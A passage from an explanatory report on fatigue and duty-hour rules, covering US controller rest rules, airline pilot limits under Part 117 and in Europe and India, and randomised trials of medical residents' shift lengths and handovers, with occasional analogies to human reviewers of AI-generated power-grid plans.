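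A rest rule can therefore increase overtime at facilities with too few controllers, as the union warned, but better scheduling could probably avoid some of the extra overtime at others. The National Academies recommended analysing how longer rest periods affect the number of controllers each facility needs. The 12-hour rule applied throughout 2025, so the FAA could compare overtime and sleep before and after it began. Without that comparison, neither side can show whether the suspension prevented more fatigue than it caused.

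### The rule for 2027

When the two sides suspended the rule in 2025, they promised to review, in time for the 2027 schedules, how to address the fatigue that the 2-2-1 rotation causes. This was a weaker promise than their 2024 agreement to look for ways to eliminate the rotation.

*FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that several major airports still had staffing shortages. More than 400 people who identified themselves as controllers told the Washington Examiner that the system was at breaking point, according to *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026). *Air traffic controllers are still waiting on 2.8% of their congressionally approved pay raise* (Wagner, 2026) reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, was holding back part of a pay rise until the agency made better use of its existing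 workforce.

In October the FAA and the union agreed on releasing the money and on new procedures for scheduling, recording time and reassigning controllers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*). It is unclear whether those procedures settle how much rest a controller must have before a midnight shift in 2027. The notice that suspended the 12-hour requirement expires on 31 December 2026, so the requirement should return the next day unless the FAA extends the suspension or changes the underlying order.

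## What do the rules for airline pilots require?

Part 117 of the US aviation regulations limits an airline pilot in an ordinary two-pilot crew to between 9 and 14 hours of duty, depending on when the pilot starts and how many flights the pilot makes that day. This follows the body clock more closely than the limit for British controllers, which is 10 hours whether they start at 8 a.m. or noon. The FAA published Part 117 in January 2012, and it took effect two years later. The full text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022).

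### The Colgan Air crash

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain reacted wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. He had apparently spent the previous night in the airline's crew room, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to her base near New York. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not say how much this contributed to the crash. In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to write new limits based on sleep science.

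Both pilots had been off duty for much longer than the 10 hours that Part 117 now requires. The problem was where they spent that time, and a longer minimum rest would not have changed that. The rule's fixed numbers therefore address a different danger from the one that prompted them.

### How start time and number of flights set the limit

Part 117 limits the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. It is usually a little shorter than the duty period, which also includes any tasks after parking. The limits below, in hours, come from *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

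| Start time | 1 or 2 flights | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3.59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 to 4.59 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 to 5.59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 6 to 6.59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7 to 11.59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Noon to 12.59 p.m. | 13 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 1 to 4.59 p.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 5 to 9.59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 to 10.59 p.m. | 11 | 10 | 9 |
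| 11 to 11.59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot who reports at 4.30 a.m. for four flights has a limit of 10 hours and must finish by 2.30 p.m. If the airline moves the start half an hour later, to 5 a.m., the limit rises to 12 hours and the pilot can work until 5 p.m., two and a half hours later than before. There is good reason to be strict about very early starts, because pilots sleep less before them, as controllers do. *Fatigue in Aviation* cites studies in which pilots slept for 6.5 hours before an 8 a.m. take-off but only 5.5 hours before a duty that began between 4 and 5 a.m.

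A pilot who reports at noon for two flights may work for 13 hours, until 1 a.m. With seven flights the limit is 11.5 hours, so the pilot must finish by 11.30 p.m. The table shortens the limit to account for the workload of the extra take-offs and landings.

For starts between 7 a.m. and 12.59 p.m., even the longest permitted duty ends by 1.59 a.m., just before the circadian low. The table allows other pilots to work during the low. One who starts at 5 p.m. can work until 5 a.m., and one who starts at 11 p.m. can work until 9 a.m.

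If a pilot has not adjusted to the local time zone, the limit falls by half an hour and depends on the time in the last zone to which the pilot had adjusted. Flight time has a separate limit of 9 hours for a two-pilot crew that reports between 5 a.m. and 7.59 p.m., and 8 hours at other times. Airlines can plan longer flights if they carry extra pilots who take turns to sleep. With four pilots and a proper bunk, the flight duty period can reach 19 hours. The pilot who will land the plane must have two consecutive hours for rest in the second half of that period.

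### Rest, cumulative caps and extensions

Before any flight duty, a pilot must have at least 10 hours off, including an opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. If a delayed hotel bus or a late call from the airline makes 8 hours impossible, the pilot must tell the airline and cannot report for work until after a rest period that includes that opportunity. The controllers' 10-hour rule does not guarantee an 8-hour sleep opportunity.

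Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours free of duty in every seven days. The cumulative caps are:

- 60 hours of flight duty in any 7 days, and 190 in any 28 days
- 100 hours of flight time in any 28 days, and 1,000 in any 365 days

A pilot could therefore work four 14-hour duties in a week, but not five. Airlines may schedule no more than three consecutive duties that overlap the circadian low, or five if the pilot has at least 2 hours in a suitable place to sleep during each one.

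If something unforeseen happens before take-off, such as bad weather, the captain and the airline can agree to extend the flight duty period by up to 2 hours. They can extend it by more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next 30-hour rest. The airline must report such an extension to the FAA within 10 days and, if the cause was within its control, say how it will prevent a repeat. Once the aircraft is in the air, the crew can exceed the limit for as long as it takes to land safely.

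Part 117 also counts time spent waiting for work. A pilot on short-call reserve, who may have to come in at short notice, can be on call for up to 14 hours. The time on call and the duty that follows cannot total more than 16 hours or the limit in the table plus 4 hours, whichever is less. For example, a pilot who goes on call at 6 a.m. and starts a two-flight duty at 2 p.m. must finish by 10 p.m. Without the time on call, the same duty could last until 2 a.m.

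### The duty to refuse work

Even within the limits in the table, an airline must not assign a flight duty to a pilot who arrives too tired to do it safely, and the pilot must not accept it. If a pilot reports being too tired to continue, the airline must not let them. Before each flight, every pilot must explicitly state that they are fit for duty.

Because the airline and the pilot are both responsible, neither can excuse a dangerous flight by saying the schedule was legal. But the airline often has to rely on the pilot's own judgment, which sleep loss can impair. A pilot may also keep quiet to avoid losing pay or stranding passengers. Part 117 requires yearly fatigue training for schedulers and managers as well as pilots, which may make it easier for pilots to report fatigue honestly.

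### Why cargo pilots are exempt

The FAA proposed to include cargo pilots but left them out of the final rule because it calculated that the costs would far exceed the benefits. It estimated that including them would cost about $306 million, and that preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million, depending on the size of the crew. Cargo aircraft carry only a few people, so preventing a cargo crash saves fewer lives than preventing a passenger crash. Cargo airlines follow separate limits but can choose to apply Part 117 instead, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) states for international cargo flights.

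The calculation is partly reasonable, because money spent on rest for cargo pilots might save more lives elsewhere. However, cargo crews do much of their flying at night, when the risk of fatigue is greatest, and they share airspace with passenger aircraft. The exemption is based on how much damage regulators expect a crash to cause, not on how much sleep cargo pilots need. By the same reasoning, reviewers of AI plans for a power grid would qualify for protection sooner than equally tired reviewers of plans for a warehouse.

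### The European limits

Europe's limits also vary with start time and number of flights. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014* (2014). For crews adjusted to local time, the basic limits compare with the American ones as follows:

| Start time and number of flights | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m., two flights | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| 5 a.m., four flights | 12 hours | 11 hours |
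| 8 a.m., two flights | 14 hours | 13 hours |
| Noon, two flights | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| 11 p.m., two flights | 10 hours | 11 hours |

The American rule is stricter at night than the European one and more generous in the morning. European limits change in steps of 15 minutes through much of the day, so an airline usually gains less time by moving a start slightly than it would under the American rule. European airlines can also plan a one-hour extension up to twice in seven days, in return for extra rest. *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* (2023), one of the detailed specifications from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), rules out this extension for starts between 7 p.m. and 6.14 a.m.

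When something unforeseen happens after the crew report for work, European rules allow the captain to extend the duty by up to 2 hours, or 3 with extra pilots on board. The captain must first ask all the crew how alert they are. If circumstances could cause severe fatigue, the captain must shorten the duty or lengthen the rest. Airlines must not punish anyone for these decisions, and must send the regulator a report of any extension longer than an hour.

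An airline could still abuse the captain's discretion by publishing schedules that always run late. The Commission's regulation partly prevents this by requiring the airline to change the schedule or the crew arrangements if more than a third of the duties in a schedule exceed the maximum during a season. An employer who allowed reviewers to stay late in emergencies could use a similar test to check whether the emergencies were really a staffing problem.

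EASA requires airlines to design their procedures so that the combination of standby at home and flying does not keep crew awake for more than 18 hours, a limit that is rare among duty-time rules. *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, a study for EASA (Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen, 2025), found signs that the limit works, but it may not protect people who slept too little beforehand.

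### Sleeping in the cockpit

European rules allow controlled rest, in which one pilot stops work and may sleep in the cockpit seat while the other flies. EASA intends it for unexpected fatigue. According to EASA's *FAQ n.47640*, an airline cannot count controlled rest as part of a rest period or use it to justify a longer duty. The guidance suggests a break of no more than 45 minutes, with about 30 minutes of sleep, followed by 20 minutes for sleep inertia to fade. The pilot should then receive a briefing before taking control again.

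The best-known evidence for such naps comes from a NASA experiment published in 1994. Mark Rosekind, who was a member of the FAA's 2024 panel, led the study of 21 pilots on long flights across the Pacific. Twelve had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats and slept for about 26 minutes on average. Towards the end of the flight, they reacted faster and showed fewer signs of drowsiness than the nine who had no planned rest. These aircraft had three-person crews, so two people stayed awake during each nap, whereas a modern two-pilot cockpit would have only one.

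The FAA accepts that naps work, but its guidance, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, authorises them in flight only when the airline carries extra crew, so that two pilots remain on the flight deck.

European pilots often use controlled rest to prevent fatigue they expect. In Roelen and colleagues' study, 38% of pilots took controlled rest at least once, and in almost 30% of cases they did so for this reason. A quarter of the 80 naps with a recorded length lasted more than 30 minutes. Pilots who had rested were as likely to be very sleepy near the end of the last flight as pilots on similar duties who had not. Roelen and colleagues think the naps probably helped, because the pilots who took them may have been more tired to begin with. That is plausible, but the pilots chose when to rest, so the comparison is weaker evidence than NASA's experiment.

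### India's stricter limits and the IndiGo cancellations

Stricter limits require more pilots, and India's largest airline did not have enough ready. The country's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), introduced new rules in two phases in 2025. *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reports that the rules extended the definition of night by an hour, so that it runs from midnight to 6 a.m., allowed only two landings during those hours, and limited many night duties to 10 hours. The night restrictions took effect on 1 November.

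A month later, IndiGo, which carries about 65% of India's domestic passengers, began to cancel flights in large numbers. It cancelled more than 2,000 in just over a week, according to *IndiGo ordered to cut flights by 5%* (Sinico, 2025). On 5 December it cancelled every departure from Delhi. Estimates of the number of stranded passengers range from nearly 300,000 (Mathrubhumi) to nearly a million (Dinakaran, 2026, *One airline, nationwide disruption*).

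That same day, the DGCA exempted IndiGo's Airbus A320 fleet from some of the night rules until 10 February 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *DGCA grants IndiGo temporary exemption from crew duty rules till 2026*, 2025). The agency promised to check every fifteen days whether the airline was hiring enough crew. It then ordered IndiGo to cut its flights by 5%, and later fined the airline 222 million rupees for failures in operations and crew planning.

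The stricter limits triggered the crisis, but poor planning seems to have caused most of it. India's aviation ministry said that IndiGo had underestimated how the rules would affect the supply of pilots, and DW reported that other airlines had no similar problems. IndiGo had no spare crew in December. By February its reserve was about 3%, Mathrubhumi reported. The exemption ended on schedule, according to the state broadcaster's report *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (News On AIR, 2026).

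The rules have not yet taken full effect. Relaxations allow up to three night landings if some fall near the start or end of the night and other conditions are met, including rest twice as long as the duty. In October 2026 the DGCA extended these relaxations for the third time, to 31 March 2027. Airlines say full compliance would require about 25% more pilots, at a time of high fuel prices and longer routes. The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the regulator to withdraw the extension and publish the data behind it. The DGCA says there will be no easing after March, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026), though the three extensions so far give airlines some reason to expect a fourth extension.

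### How tired pilots are on lawful schedules

Whether the limits justify this cost depends partly on how tired pilots become while obeying them. *A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue* (Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) followed 265 pilots and 127 cabin crew from 24 airlines, all volunteers, for up to two weeks each. They wore wrist monitors, kept sleep diaries, and rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 shortly before descent, when their workload was about to increase. The researchers counted 7 or more as high fatigue, where 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort and 9 means fighting sleep.

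| Type of duty | Chance of high fatigue before descent |
|---|---|
| Day | 15% |
| Early start | 19% |
| Late finish (roughly 11 p.m. to 2 a.m.) | 31% |
| Night, 10 hours or less | 32% |
| Night, more than 10 hours | 41% |
| Night, covering the whole circadian low | 42% |

Duties that overlapped the circadian low had roughly triple the odds of high fatigue. On night duties that covered the whole low, crew had slept only 3.9 hours on average in the 24 hours before descent and had been awake for almost 18 hours. Among crew on night duties, each extra hour of sleep in the previous 24 hours lowered the odds of high fatigue by about 16%.

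Night duties over 10 hours look worse in the table, but the difference almost disappeared when Sallinen and colleagues compared one duty per person and adjusted for age, sex and job. The odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 1.85, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible. The researchers also warn against concluding that length does not matter, because very few of the night duties were short.

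The effect of duty length is clearer by day. Roelen and colleagues found that high fatigue became more likely as daytime duties grew longer and as the number of flights increased. They judged the basic design of the European limits sound, but thought tightening them might not help because so many causes of fatigue interact. The highest risk in either study, close to 70%, was on overnight flights of more than 11 hours by crews whose body clocks were between time zones, though that figure is based on few flights.

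These ratings measure sleepiness rather than mistakes, and the 392 participants were fewer than a quarter of those who had registered. The researchers also did not set out to recruit airlines that used exceptions to the standard limits. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a legal roster keeps a crew alert at night. EASA concluded that fixed limits alone were not enough. Since 2023 its specifications have required airlines to manage fatigue actively on night duties and late finishes, even when those duties are within the limits.

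### Whether Part 117 has worked

Direct evidence that Part 117 reduced fatigue or accidents is scarce, and the accident record is weaker evidence than it seems. After the Colgan Air crash, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without an accident that killed more than one person, until a collision near Washington in January 2025. But almost five of those years had passed before Part 117 took effect. Congress had also responded to the crash by requiring most new airline first officers to have 1,500 flight hours, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rest rules from that of more experienced pilots.

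Cargo pilots fly similar aircraft outside the rule, so they could serve as a comparison group. Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison, and cargo crews fly more at night, but researchers could compare how long cargo and passenger pilots sleep before similar duties.

The European studies are the closest available evidence on how well Part 117's limits work. They support its lower limits for days with many flights. They give less reason to expect its shorter night duties to reduce fatigue much, because a pilot who starts at 11 p.m. and works the permitted 10 hours still flies through the whole circadian low.

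## What happened when medical residents' hours were cut?

Serious errors in hospitals, unlike fatal airline crashes, are common enough for researchers to compare how often they happen under different schedules. Researchers have done this by randomly assigning medical residents to longer or shorter shifts. Residents on shorter shifts made fewer serious errors in an influential trial published in 2004, but more in a much larger trial published in 2020.

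People suspected that long shifts cause errors before any of the limits existed. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) cites a 1971 experiment in which interns (first-year residents) made almost twice as many mistakes reading heart tracings after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep. It also cites a survey in which 41% of junior doctors named fatigue as a cause of their most serious mistake.

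### The limits since 1989

In March 1984, 18-year-old Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital under the care of tired residents. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* describes her death as the tipping point for reforming how US residents are trained and supervised. New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), the private body that accredits US residency programmes, set national limits in 2003 and has changed them twice since.

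| Rule | Longest week | Longest shift |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, 1989 | 80 hours | 24 hours |
| United States, 2003 | 80 hours | 30 hours |
| United States, 2011 | 80 hours | 16 hours for interns, 28 for other residents |
| United States, since 2017 | 80 hours | 28 hours |
| European Union, in hospitals since 2009 | 48 hours | About 13 hours |

The 28-hour and 30-hour limits allow 24 hours of ordinary work plus a few more for tasks such as handing over patients. The American weekly limit is an average over four weeks, so a resident could work 100 hours a week for three weeks and 20 in the fourth. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, complained that the 2003 rules allowed up to 88 hours a week and included no fines for hospitals that broke them.

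The 16-hour cap for interns lasted six years. The ACGME introduced it without setting firm limits on workload or providing money for extra staff, according to *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020). The ACGME dropped the cap in 2017, after FIRST, a trial of surgical residents, found that the cap made no difference to deaths or serious complications. Two other large trials, iCOMPARE and ROSTERS, reported their patient safety results only in 2019 and 2020, too late to inform that decision.

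### Fewer errors with a fourth intern

The 2004 trial took place in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work of a unit, and each stayed overnight every third night. Their scheduled weeks averaged 77 to 81 hours, with up to 34 hours of continuous work. The new schedule required a fourth intern and split the overnight shift in two, with one intern working from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and another from 9 p.m. to 1 p.m. the next day. This limited continuous work to about 16 hours and the week to between 60 and 63 hours.

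Each intern worked three weeks on each schedule, with one schedule in each unit, and the researchers randomly chose which schedule went with which unit. Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted suspected errors. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern was on, then judged each suspected error. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

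| Interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient but caused no detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 (difference not significant) |

The interns made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts. On both schedules, other people caught about half of the errors in time. One intern was about to drain fluid from the left side of a patient's chest when the senior resident pointed out that the fluid was on the right. Another ordered ten times the correct dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a nurse noticed. A third calculated that a patient had retained 20 millilitres of fluid when the true figure was 2,000. The nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for the calculation to be checked.

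Diagnostic errors fell most sharply, from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, which makes them 5.6 times as common on the long shifts. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review from Japan, mistakenly gives this ratio for medical errors in general. The ratio is also based on few diagnostic errors, 24 on the long shifts and 3 on the shorter ones.

The trial is weaker evidence that shorter shifts prevent harm. Errors by all staff in the two units caused preventable harm to patients at almost the same rate on both schedules, 38.6 and 38.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. Landrigan and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference in errors, and it was too small to detect any plausible difference in harm. The doctors who observed the interns also knew which schedule each intern was on, and may have looked harder for mistakes at the end of a long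 shift.

A companion study, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004), tested whether fatigue could explain the difference by following 20 interns on both schedules. On the shorter shifts, the interns worked nearly 20 hours less a week and used much of that time to sleep, getting nearly an hour more a day. The researchers also recorded the interns' eye movements at work to detect the slow rolling that marks the onset of sleep. The extra sleep made the interns more alert, and during overnight work these failures of attention were less than half as frequent as on the old schedule.

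*Healthy working time arrangements for healthcare personnel and patients* reports that a small British trial, with only 19 doctors, also found significantly fewer errors when some doctors' weeks were cut from 56 hours to 48. The errors were counted in more than 400 patient records. Doctors on the shorter week slept half an hour more a day, but that difference in sleep could have been due to chance.

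### The drive home

Long shifts also endanger residents. In *Extended Work Shifts and the Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes among Interns* (2005), Barger and colleagues analysed 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns across the United States. An intern's odds of a crash on the way home were 2.3 times as high after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a shorter one (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3), and the odds of a near miss were 5.9 times as high. Each additional long shift in a month raised the risk of a crash on the way home by about 16%.

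The 16-hour cap seems to have reduced this danger. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) describes a study by Weaver and colleagues in which interns' risk of a crash fell by 24% after 2011. Needle and blade injuries fell by more than 40%.

These results come from surveys, which are more reliable for crashes than for medical errors because a crash is hard to forget or misjudge. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger's group asked interns to report their own mistakes and any harm that resulted. Interns who believe that long shifts are dangerous may be quicker to blame a mistake on one, and interns cannot report mistakes they did not notice. The same problems affect a later comparison of national surveys from before and after the cap, summarised in Zona Medica's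 *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes*.

The evidence on residents' driving is more consistent than the evidence on patients, plausibly because a shorter shift leaves residents less tired without changing the drive. In the hospital, a shorter shift can also change how many patients a resident has and how well the resident knows them.

### The trials of flexible hours

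The FIRST and iCOMPARE trials released some residency programmes from the 16-hour cap already in force to see whether patients came to harm. These flexible programmes still had to keep to an 80-hour week, but according to Penn LDI's *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents' Sleep or Patient Safety?*, those in iCOMPARE had no limit on shift length and no compulsory time off between shifts.

The FIRST trial covered 117 general surgery programmes. About 9% of patients died or had a serious complication, both in the flexible-hours group and in the standard-hours group. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* also gives the views of 4,330 residents. Those with flexible hours were less likely to think their duty-hour rules harmed patient safety or continuity of care, but more likely to think the rules harmed their personal lives. The two groups were about equally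 satisfied with their education.

In iCOMPARE, researchers randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, compared the share of patients who died within 30 days in the trial year with the share in the year before. Physician's Weekly gives the results:

| | Year before the trial | Trial year |
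|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Standard hours, with the 16-hour cap | 12.7% | 12.2% |

Both trials tested for "non-inferiority", meaning whether flexible hours were worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance. In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point, or ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Mortality fell by 0.4 points more in the capped programmes, and the upper end of the plausible range for that difference was 0.93 points, so flexible hours passed. But a policy could pass this test and still cause several extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Landrigan and Czeisler, who worked on both the 2004 trial and ROSTERS, considered iCOMPARE too small for the question. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the trial's protocol, shows that the ACGME paid for part of the trial. The council had an interest in the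 answer, but its funding doesn't invalidate the result.

Mortality is also an insensitive measure of fatigue's effects. Suppose tired interns caused 3 of every 100 deaths in these hospitals, and the cap prevented half of them. Mortality would fall from 12.5% to about 12.3%. That would save nearly two lives per 1,000 patients, but the change is much smaller than the trial could reliably detect. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues for the opposite priority, that researchers should separate errors without consequences from outcomes such as preventable harm and death. Both concerns are reasonable, because a hospital exists to keep patients alive, and someone else catches most of an intern's errors before they lead to a death.

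The more basic problem with iCOMPARE is that interns slept about as long under both policies. Over 14 days, 205 interns in flexible programmes averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day and 193 in capped programmes averaged 7.03, a difference of 11 minutes. In the 2004 trial the difference was nearly an hour. iCOMPARE is therefore good evidence about the effect of the 16-hour rule as hospitals applied it, but not about the effect of giving residents more sleep.

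### More errors on shorter shifts

In the ROSTERS trial, Landrigan, Czeisler and their colleagues repeated the design of the 2004 trial on a larger scale, in six US paediatric intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a schedule of day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. The researchers randomised the order and gave people four months to get used to each schedule before collecting data. Observers followed residents for 72,102 hours.

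| | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Everyone's serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |
| Residents' working week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Residents' sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Days with less than 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |

After adjustment for differences between units and periods, residents made serious errors 53% more often on the shorter shifts (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). The researchers had expected fewer errors on shorter shifts, and some of them had argued for such shifts for years, so their own hopes are unlikely to have produced this result.

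Fatigue does not explain the result either, since residents slept about half an hour more a day on the shorter shifts and performed better on tests of alertness. But each of them had to look after 31% more patients. Landrigan and colleagues note earlier evidence that safety may decline when an intensive care doctor has more than seven patients a day, and the average in ROSTERS rose from just below seven to well above it.

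The results varied widely between units. At the three units where residents had the most patients to begin with, errors rose on the shorter shifts to 1.5, 2.4 and 5.9 times their previous rate. At the unit where residents had the fewest patients, errors fell by 76%. The other two showed no clear change. An effect of workload would fit this pattern, but it comes from only six units, which also differed in other ways, such as how closely senior doctors supervised the residents.

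Landrigan and colleagues also tried to adjust statistically for workload, but the result depended on the method. When they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous variable, shorter shifts cut errors by 46%. When they grouped it into four bands, the reduction was 26%, but with three bands, shorter shifts increased errors by 32%. The researchers call the finding exploratory. The full title of Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* is more definite, attributing the error rates to high numbers of patients per resident. Workload is the best explanation offered so far, but ROSTERS did not prove it.

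Errors that did not involve residents (the total in the table minus residents' own errors) rose from about 53 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days, proportionally more than residents' errors did. The nurses and senior doctors had kept the same schedules. Perhaps residents with too many patients had less time to catch other people's mistakes, or left more work for others to do. The observers also knew which schedule was in force and may have recorded more errors on one than on the other. In the 2004 trial, errors that did not involve interns hardly changed.

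### Hours and workload

A hospital has to look after its patients for all 168 hours of the week, so fewer hours per resident mean fewer residents present unless the hospital adds staff. On average,

patients per resident = patients ÷ (residents on the roster × weekly hours ÷ 168)

If the working week falls from 80 hours to 60, a unit needs four residents for every three it had before. The 2004 trial used four interns working about 61 hours a week (244 hours of cover) in place of three working about 79 (237 hours). The interns slept more and had no more patients each.

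In ROSTERS, each unit decided how to staff the new schedule. The shorter week alone would have raised the number of patients per resident by about 10%. The units also had 7% more patient-days in the months with shorter shifts. Together these account for only part of the 31% rise, so some units probably also had fewer residents on the roster.

A rough calculation combining the two trials suggests that the extra patients could cancel almost all of the benefit of the extra sleep. In the 2004 trial, where workload stayed the same, shorter shifts cut interns' serious errors by 26%. If errors per patient rise in proportion to the number of patients each resident has, the 31% heavier load in ROSTERS would bring the error rate back to 97% of its original level (0.74 × 1.31 = 0.97). Errors in ROSTERS actually rose, so they may increase faster than workload once a resident has too much to do, or something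 else may also have gone wrong in those units.

The four trials differ in enough ways that their results need not conflict:

| Trial | What researchers assigned at random | Extra sleep on shorter shifts | Staffing on shorter shifts | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | A detailed schedule | Nearly an hour a day | Four interns instead of three | Serious errors |
| FIRST | Whether the cap applied | Not measured | Not recorded | Deaths and serious complications |
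| iCOMPARE | Whether the cap applied | 11 minutes a day | Up to each programme | Deaths within 30 days |
| ROSTERS | A type of schedule, staffed as each unit chose | About 33 minutes a day | 31% more patients per resident | Serious errors |

The Boston trial was the only one of the four that gave residents much more sleep without giving them more patients, and the only one in which shorter shifts clearly helped. It was also the smallest, and took place in a single hospital that had enough money for an extra intern and a research team on the ward at all hours. Some limits may not reduce hours. In an American study of paediatric residents cited in the Japanese review, new restrictions changed neither their working hours nor their sleep.

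Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies, most of them American, and reported that patients' odds of dying within 30 days were 16% lower where shifts were 16 hours or less. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing death rates before and after a new rule. Hospital care improves over time for many reasons, and in a decade-long comparison all of that improvement looks like an effect of the rule. When the reviewers left out studies longer than five years, the overall benefit of shorter shifts disappeared outside surgery. In the randomised trials alone, the risk of death was 2% higher with shorter shifts, with a confidence interval from no difference to 5% higher. On this evidence, hospitals have little reason to expect that shorter shifts alone will save lives or cause many deaths.

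The same arithmetic would apply to a team of plan reviewers. If four people go from 12-hour to 8-hour shifts and the AI system sends as many plans as before, the employer needs six reviewers to keep each person's hourly workload the same. With only four, reviewers would have a third less time for each plan, so they might miss more faults despite being better rested.

### Handovers

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. A patient who stays for three days is handed over twice if residents work 24-hour shifts and five times if they work 12-hour shifts. Information can get lost at each handover, such as a test result that is still due or an allergy that a relative mentioned.

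An early study of New York's limits suggested that cutting hours could do more harm than good. As Landrigan and colleagues describe it, the state's rules reduced residents' hours but left them looking after more patients they did not know, and complications became more common. At another hospital, a new schedule reduced both residents' hours and their cover of unfamiliar patients, and errors fell. Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the results.

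The Boston researchers therefore planned the handovers as carefully as the hours. They scheduled an hour's overlap between the outgoing and incoming interns each evening and wrote a computer template for the information to pass on. But the interns never fully adopted the template, and some teams skipped the evening meeting, so the night intern often did not know a new patient's history and presented the case badly the next morning. Many staff concluded that communication had got worse. The error rate still fell, which suggests that fatigue had been causing more errors in those units than poor handovers did.

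On the shorter shifts in ROSTERS, more patients changed hands each evening at all six units, but errors rose at only three, so more handovers alone probably did not cause the increase. Some units may have handled handovers better than others, although Landrigan and colleagues found no obvious sign of this in the units' procedures.

Better handovers are possible without longer ones. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a method called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the five things that a handover should include:

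- **I**llness severity, or how worried the next doctor should be
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list, with a time and a person for each task
- **S**ituation awareness, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back and asks questions

Residents also received training, and senior doctors watched some handovers and commented on them. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. The spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The researchers compared the months before and after the change rather than assigning hospitals at random, so other improvements may have contributed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

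The fourth and fifth items matter most for the grid reviewer. A shift log may record that a crew locked a breaker open, but an outgoing reviewer who follows I-PASS would add that any plan to move load through that breaker will fail, and the incoming reviewer would repeat this aloud. This takes very little effort, and it helps the incoming reviewer catch such a plan at 4 a.m.

### South Korea's shorter week

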